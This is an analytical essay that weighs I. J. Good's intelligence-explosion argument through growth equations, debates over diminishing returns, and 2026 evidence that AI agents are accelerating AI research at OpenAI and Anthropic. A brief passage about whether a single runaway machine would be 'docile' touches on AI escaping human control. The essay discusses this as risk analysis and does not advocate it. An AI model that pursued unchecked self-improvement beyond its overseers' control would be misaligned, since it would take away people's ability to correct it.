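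Chalmers also makes an exception for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A defeater can be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or it can be a motive. People might decide not to build the machines, governments might forbid them, or the machines, like the one in Good's story, might not want successors. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. But when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would prevent such research, the consensus was that it would not, for fear that a foreign power would build the machines first.

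If a machine used its full ability and still produced only a tiny improvement, the proportionality thesis would be false. Such diminishing returns would not be a defeater in this sense, because nothing would have stopped the machine from using its ability.

### The growth equation

Counting steps leaves out how long they take. A simple model that includes time is

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is the machines' ability to design machines, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c sets the time scale. The exponent r measures how strongly the machines' present ability affects the speed of further improvement. When I doubles, ability rises 2^r times as fast. With c = 0.1 and I = 1 at the start, the model gives:

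| r | I at time 5 | I at time 10 | Time until I = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | about 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 180 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 46 |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | 9.9 |

If r is 1, growth is exponential, and each gain of 10% takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, each gain takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time and I becomes infinite at a finite time. The values in the rows are close at time 5 but differ enormously later, so a short record of past progress would be a poor guide to r.

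Ability grows without limit in all of these rows, even when r is −1. The claim that returns diminish is therefore different from the claim that intelligence has a limit. Modeling a limit would require an extra term in the equation to stop growth.

Ord shows how r can come out of an economic model of research, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the efficiency of the AI software. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as A rises. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling their efficiency doubles the labour, so L is proportional to A, and

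r = 1 + λ − β

This exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. An explosion can therefore happen even if ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as the growing supply of artificial researchers more than makes up for it. Ord points out that in this model the same computers yield more research labour, but no machine becomes more intelligent than its predecessors. He considers the model something of a lower limit, because machines could also work on raising their intelligence.

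The infinite values matter less than they seem to. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects an actual infinity, and he shows that the models produce one too easily. The equation lets every tiny improvement immediately speed up the next, but real machines improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each one. Computing the r = 2 row in steps of one time unit, with each new I equal to the old I plus 0.1 × I², gives an ability of about 6.1 at time 10 instead of infinity, and about 16,000 at time 15.

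This correction undermines the claim of infinite ability, but not the claim of an explosion. Ord proves that ability can become infinite on a definite date only if the time each step takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Good's argument requires only an explosion as defined in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), in which AI progress keeps raising its own growth rate but ability need not become infinite.

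### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky frames the same question in terms of investment. An AI that improves itself can do more thinking and use it to improve itself further, and he asks how much additional thinking each improvement makes possible.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1, the reaction dies out. Above 1, it grows. In Good's case, k is the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before. Steady gains of 10% have a k of 1.1, since each is 10% of a larger amount. When k stays at some value below 1, the gains add up to

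total gain = first gain / (1 − k)

Gains that shrink at each step can still add up to a large improvement. If each gain is k times the one before, the total is twice the first gain when k is 0.5 and a hundred times when k is 0.99.

The reactor also shows that k does not determine the speed. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky therefore separates three cases:

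- If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each improvement costs far more than the last, and machines as able as von Neumann find that the easy discoveries have gone.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single machine matters much.
- If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, one AI improves its own software, or gets hold of more computers, and soon far surpasses people.

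Yudkowsky expects the last case, and his main evidence comes from human evolution. The change from *Homo erectus* to modern people did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each increase in intelligence had been much harder to produce than the one before, the intervals should have grown. Evolution also works without foresight and at a roughly constant pace, so researchers who became more intelligent as they went along should do better.

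Good argued from evolutionary time in a similar way in 1962, and both arguments face the objection that what is easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky accepts that the two kinds of difficulty differ and that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. He also considers the possibility that people owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which let them pool knowledge. If so, the lead came from a threshold that can be crossed only once. He answers that people have probably not crossed every such threshold, since they cannot copy their minds onto more hardware or rewrite their own mental processes.

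Even if Yudkowsky is right about all this, the evidence stops at the human level. It is a longer record than Chalmers's example of Turing, but it has the same weakness. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level. That is a fair reason to expect machines to somewhat surpass people, but much weaker support for the claim that returns stay high a hundred steps later.

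Yudkowsky also lists conflicting evidence. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for each steady rise in strength. But the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power, because its methods were better. Yudkowsky suspects that in many sciences exponentially growing investment has produced only constant progress. He infers that no single law covers all the cases and that researchers should model the cause of each one. In 2013 he presented the question as an open problem and his own view as one position among several.

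### Whether intelligence is one thing that could explode

All these models represent ability as a single number, and some critics deny that such a number exists. Hutter, who agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis, accepts one and uses a formal measure of intelligence. It scores a machine between 0 and 1 for how well it would achieve its goals on average across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The maximum score belongs to a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Hutter writes that, at face value, the existence of a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

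An upper limit on intelligence would keep machines from getting far ahead of people only if people were already near it. Hutter sees no good argument that they are, though he can't rule it out. If people are far below the limit, machines could far surpass them long before it made any difference. Walsh similarly argues that physics and the theory of computation set limits, and that some problems will stay out of reach however fast computers become. People face those limits too, so the limits don't prevent machines from getting far ahead.

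A more awkward problem is that changing the scale used to measure intelligence can create or remove an explosion. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program's score rises to infinity. Walsh notes the reverse case, in which exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Chalmers's argument does not require intelligence to be a single thing, which some people doubt. It requires only an ability that can be used to create systems with more of that same ability. Programming is an example, since a better programmer can write a program that is better still at programming. If such an ability explodes, so will any other ability that rises with it. Chalmers admits that nobody knows which abilities those are. Scientific ability is a better candidate than happiness, although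 an unhappy machine might be very good at creating happy systems.

This is a good answer to the doubt about a single intelligence, but programming ability needs a scale too. It helps to measure something with natural units, such as the time machines take to make a fixed list of improvements. If the list takes a year now but only a day in the future, no change of scale can remove the difference.

### Diminishing returns

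If returns fall fast enough, there is no explosion, fast or slow. Walsh illustrates this with a case in which each gain is half the previous one. He writes that most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns, with improvements easy at first and very difficult later. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote of a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make progress.

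Thorstad gives figures for the same pattern. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and even cleverer anglers are left with the harder ones.

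Thorstad's most relevant example is the computer chip. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, so they needed about eighteen times as much effort for the same rate of progress. Thorstad treats this as evidence against an explosion, but in the growth equation it could count in favour of one. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If machines had been doing the research, and the amount of research had risen in step with the number of transistors, it would have grown about three million-fold, far more than the eighteen-fold increase needed. In Ord's terms, λ is then about five times β.

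That calculation assumes that more transistors mean proportionately more research, which Thorstad denies. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

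The chess figures are less damaging than they look. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains points steadily is improving those odds exponentially. Thorstad's general point still holds. He asks defenders of the explosion to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and to explain why its growth should bring a matching gain in design ability. Chess ratings don't meet this demand, because playing chess is a different skill from designing machines.

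Thorstad argues that sustained growth on this scale is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not provided the evidence it needs, though he does not claim to show that an explosion is impossible. He cites a 1960 model in which world population grew so fast that it would become infinite by 2026. The model extended a real trend, but growth later slowed. This is a good reason not to infer an explosion from a few years of rapid progress. It gives less reason to expect machine intelligence to level off at any particular height, and if growth slowed only after a thousandfold increase, people living through it would still have experienced an explosion.

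Chalmers argues that even if the proportionality thesis fails, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still have some of the same effects. He later asked readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would probably change the world as much as a superintelligence would, but this argument relies on the speed explosion and so differs from Good's.

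### Experiments and factories

A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person still has to wait for the results of its experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that this would matter a great deal in some fields. Physicists need particle accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be short of telescope time. Mathematicians, however, are limited by little except their own thinking. Good's argument depends on whether designing an intelligent machine is limited mainly by experiments and observations, as astronomy is, or by thinking, as mathematics is.

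Yudkowsky thinks it is closer to mathematics. He expects a self-improving AI to rewrite its software or rent existing computers, and to build new chip factories only after it has run out of quicker methods. An investment that returns a tenth of a percent every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, so it is better than one that returns a hundredfold in the same time. This explains why an AI would prefer software, but not how much it could gain that way before it needed new hardware or long experiments.

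Thorstad puts the opposite case with a simple sum. If nine-tenths of a process can go as fast as anyone likes and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In general, if a share s of the original time resists all speeding up,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / s

Software and hardware both have parts that are hard to speed up, and hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. That is true if an explosion has to keep accelerating, as his definition requires, because a bottleneck sets a fixed top speed. But machines improving at ten times today's rate would make a century's progress in ten years, so the calculation supports a slower explosion better than it supports no explosion.

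A lot depends on whether s stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research in which only people can do some tasks, and the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates: the growth rate of effective computing power, and the rate at which the shrinking human share stops holding research back. If that share shrinks too slowly, the returns fall below the threshold and there is no explosion. The objection therefore rules out any explosion if the obstacles persist, but only a fast one if they gradually give way.

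### One machine or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, who had objected to Yudkowsky's argument on the Extropians' list in 1996, debated it with him again in 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, much of their disagreement was about where an explosion would happen. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of all the others, while Hanson expected progress to come from many machines and companies, each contributing only a small part.

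The case for Hanson's side starts from how knowledge spreads. Countries copy what others learn, so the country that knows most does not keep pulling further ahead, as it should if each discovery makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky gives the example of China, whose economy grew about 8% a year when Australia's grew about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. AI projects might trade improvements in the same way. The owner of a good idea could often earn more by selling it to everybody than by keeping it, as Stephen King does by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers.

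Yudkowsky replies by comparing AI systems to the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes that made early humans cleverer, so they fell ever further behind. AI systems might likewise be unable to copy each other's improvements, either because they are built too differently or because their owners keep their methods secret. High returns would also favour a single winner. If a project improves enormously within days of a breakthrough, a rival that is a week behind may never catch up. Yudkowsky leans towards one winner mainly because he expects returns to be that high, so this part of his case can't be stronger than his evidence about returns.

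Hanson's view is compatible with fast growth. According to Hutter's summary of Hanson's economic history, the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the age of farming and doubles about every fifteen years in the age of industry. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expects AI to bring the doubling time down to between a month and a year. Even at one year, the economy would grow a thousandfold in a decade. In Hanson's model, this growth comes from huge numbers of machines with human-level skills, so it could happen without any machine becoming more intelligent than a person. Hanson denies that one machine would race ahead of everyone else, and his model leaves out the rise in intelligence that Good predicted.

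Hanson also told Chalmers that the conclusion about superintelligence was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually bring people to that level without machines. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years. He doubted that culture could close the remaining gap within centuries.

Good's condition that the machine be docile also matters more if a single AI leaves all the others behind, because the outcome then depends on whether that machine is docile. If thousands of machines improve together, Yudkowsky notes, people gain something from every one that is on their side, even if many are not. But somebody would still have to find out how to make a docile machine before they all took off.

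## What AI systems that do AI research show about the argument

Nobody has built an ultraintelligent machine, so nobody knows what one would design. But if better designers build better machines, as Good thought, weaker machines should already show part of the effect. They should be doing a growing share of AI design work, and AI systems should be improving faster as a result.

AI can take over most of a laboratory's work without speeding up its research. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work and people still choose what to try next. If they now have ten times as many results to read before each choice, choosing may take as long as the whole job once did, and progress will be no faster. Kitchen made a similar point in 1996 about the designers of computers.

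### How much of the work machines do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, gives the most detailed figures. It covers the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

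The success rate varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise does not measure the agents' ability alone. The figures exaggerate the improvement if people learned to hand over easier tasks, and understate it if they began delegating harder ones.

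At OpenAI, AI agents already do most of the research, measured by hours worked. In June 2026 they still worked fewer hours than its people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-August they worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour.

The ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers said about two recent models. Those who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited the company's agent, Codex, with key insights, and another said that an idea of their own began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For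 both models, researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Suppose that a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents. The agents then multiply the team's labour by

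1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

Progress would speed up by less than that if extra researchers partly duplicated one another's work. In Ord's model, with λ at 0.5, progress would be about 1.29 times as fast (1.67^0.5). This is a rough guess based on a hypothetical question, but it shows how agents can be very valuable to researchers and still speed up progress only modestly.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Many of these forecasts extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a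 good reason to distrust dates taken from benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because agents that fail at long tasks can still save people a great deal of time on short ones.

### Whether progress has sped up

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares two trends on it. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster. Most of the growth in agent use came after the spring of 2026, so an average that starts in August 2025 would reflect little of its effect.

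The newest scores are above the old trend. Epoch's brief of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the old rate of 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months, but these models came out roughly two months apart. However, records rise in jumps, so a single gap between two companies' models is weak evidence of a new trend.

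The strongest evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, had staff for eleven weeks. They saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and past gains in efficiency, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the main findings.

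METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

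The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration.

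Good's argument also requires the machines to have caused the speed-up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace is now 2 and the old pace was 1, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and would on its own have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

If the true pace is 1.3, the same calculation gives only 1.24.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but do not explain why it lasted. This is reasoning by elimination, and readers cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes would help others go faster. In the statement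 printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even an accurate answer would measure only one person's work, and a company's programmers can all work much faster and still have to wait for the same experiments.

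A forecast from November 2026 also relies on METR's estimate. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Extracts in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* show that the group took the doubled pace and the 80% from METR, compared them with its own earlier scenario, and found them five months ahead of that scenario. The group called METR's report its single biggest source, so the forecast is not a second measurement.

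Eleven months earlier, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast in the opposite direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less speed-up before that point. Changing estimates of this speed-up have therefore moved the group's forecasts by years in both directions.

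Progress looks different when measured by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The figures OpenAI published in late 2026 show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, which is where most of OpenAI's progress came from in those years. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Any claim about the pace of progress therefore has to specify the scale, a problem that Hutter had raised about intelligence in general.

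### Returns and computing power

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort from history by comparing how fast a technology became more efficient with how fast the effort behind it grew. In Ord's model, if both grow at steady rates,

λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Ord's condition for an explosion is a ratio above 1.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. That growth rate, about 37% a year, can serve as the denominator. If spending is a fair measure of research effort, the ratio exceeded 1 when the efficiency of AI software grew by more than 37% a year, where greater efficiency means doing the same work with less computing.

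Even with a good figure for efficiency, it would be hard to tell from the historical record how much people and computers each contributed to progress, because funding for AI research buys both and the two have grown together. If most of the progress came from running more experiments, a million artificial researchers sharing today's computers would spend most of their time waiting to use them. The ratio would then overstate what machines could achieve by adding labour alone.

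Evidence on this from inside the companies is mixed. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that they had gained more computing power as well as better agents. OpenAI said computing power could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease. Its staff survey also suggests that computing power is a constraint, since researchers said they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computers.

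METR found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

METR's finding that compute did not cause the acceleration does not show that progress could continue without more compute. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, and METR ruled out only that it had begun to grow faster. The models of an intelligence explosion through software alone assume a fixed stock of computers, and no frontier company has tried to improve its AI systems under that condition.

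### Sixty years without an explosion

Mohamed El Louadi opens the sceptical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which he finished on 30 November 2025, with the claim that no machine had sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. In experiments, he writes, the gains were modest and levelled off after a cycle or two, and researchers, not models, had thought of every major new design from 2023 to 2025.

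Sixty years without an intelligence explosion, like Good's missed dates, are weak evidence about what would follow an ultraintelligent machine. Those sixty years are stronger evidence against the view that an explosion will start from machines well below Good's threshold.

El Louadi's observation about human ideas has held up fairly well. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the central ideas in October 2026, and METR learned at Anthropic that AI mostly assists research rather than doing it alone. But Codex contributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the observation no longer holds in every case.

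The claim that progress shows no acceleration has held up less well. METR dates the steeper slope at Anthropic from October 2025, a month before El Louadi finished the paper, but the paper's data end with an OpenAI model from earlier that year. The paper's main graph is also flawed. El Louadi calculated the "observed" line from the growth of training compute, using a standard formula that converts compute into predicted performance, instead of plotting measured results. Because the compute grew at a steady exponential rate, the line had to be straight on the scale El Louadi used, and it would have looked the same even if better software had doubled the pace of progress.

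El Louadi cites as evidence of diminishing returns that spending rose almost fivefold while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Rising costs alone would not rule out an explosion either, as Ord's model shows.

El Louadi's misquotation from page 33 of Good's paper also changes the argument. Good wrote there that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He started from a machine superior in all respects, but the misquotation makes that machine his conclusion and makes him appear to have promised that machines like today's would lead to it.

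### Good's machine and today's

Good was right about much of the design. Today's leading models are large neural networks that handle ordinary language well, and companies train them partly by reinforcement. A coding agent can also write and run programs, so it has an ordinary computer "at its beck and call", as Good wanted.

Good was wrong about how people would build such capable machines. He thought they would need to understand more about the brain, human thought or both. Companies also first train a network to predict huge amounts of text and only later reward it for good answers, rather than teaching it like a child, as Good expected.

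AI systems that do AI research differ most from Good's ultraintelligent machine in ability. OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to serve models, so they are far from ultraintelligent. They are closer to the partnership of people and machines that Good expected to come first, in which the machine would be faster and more accurate and the person more imaginative.

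Good doubted that this division would last. He wrote that programmers could reduce much of the imagination in chess to routine, because much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master. OpenAI's researchers now claim a similar advantage over machines in what they call research taste, the ability to tell which ideas deserve a test. One of them had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. If taste turns out to be mostly routine, as Good thought imagination in chess was, machines could soon take over the part of research that people still lead.

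### Telling an explosion from a single speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold Anthropic has set itself for dramatic acceleration. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold.

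That would satisfy both of the predictions at the start of this section, but a doubled pace is not yet an explosion. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising. Take METR's central figure, and suppose that the pace changes after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Three futures then fit the record up to October 2026:

| Pace from October 2026, where the old rate is 1 | Old-rate progress by April 2027 | Time to make ten more years' worth |
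|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 1 year's worth | 5 years |
| Rises by ever smaller amounts: 2.5, 2.75, 2.88 and so on | 1.25 years' worth | 3.6 years |
| Keeps doubling: 4, 8, 16 and so on | 2 years' worth | just under 1 year |

The last row is the kind of extrapolation Cotra means when she writes that compounding acceleration would naively imply superintelligence within a year. Ord's point about generation time counts against it, because a company would have to design, train and test new models in the eleven days that the final two years' worth of progress would take.

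Half a year of scores might be enough to distinguish the first row from the last, but probably not from the second. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which covers both 2 and 2.5, and it took a year of data to get it that narrow.

The clearest evidence for an explosion would be a series of equal improvements that each took less time than the one before, while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same. Evidence against one would be intervals that stopped shrinking even as agents did more of the research, or progress that slowed whenever the supply of new computers did. To test directly whether better agents cause faster progress, companies could randomly assign research teams either the newest agents or last year's, and compare how much each team improved a model with the same computing budget.
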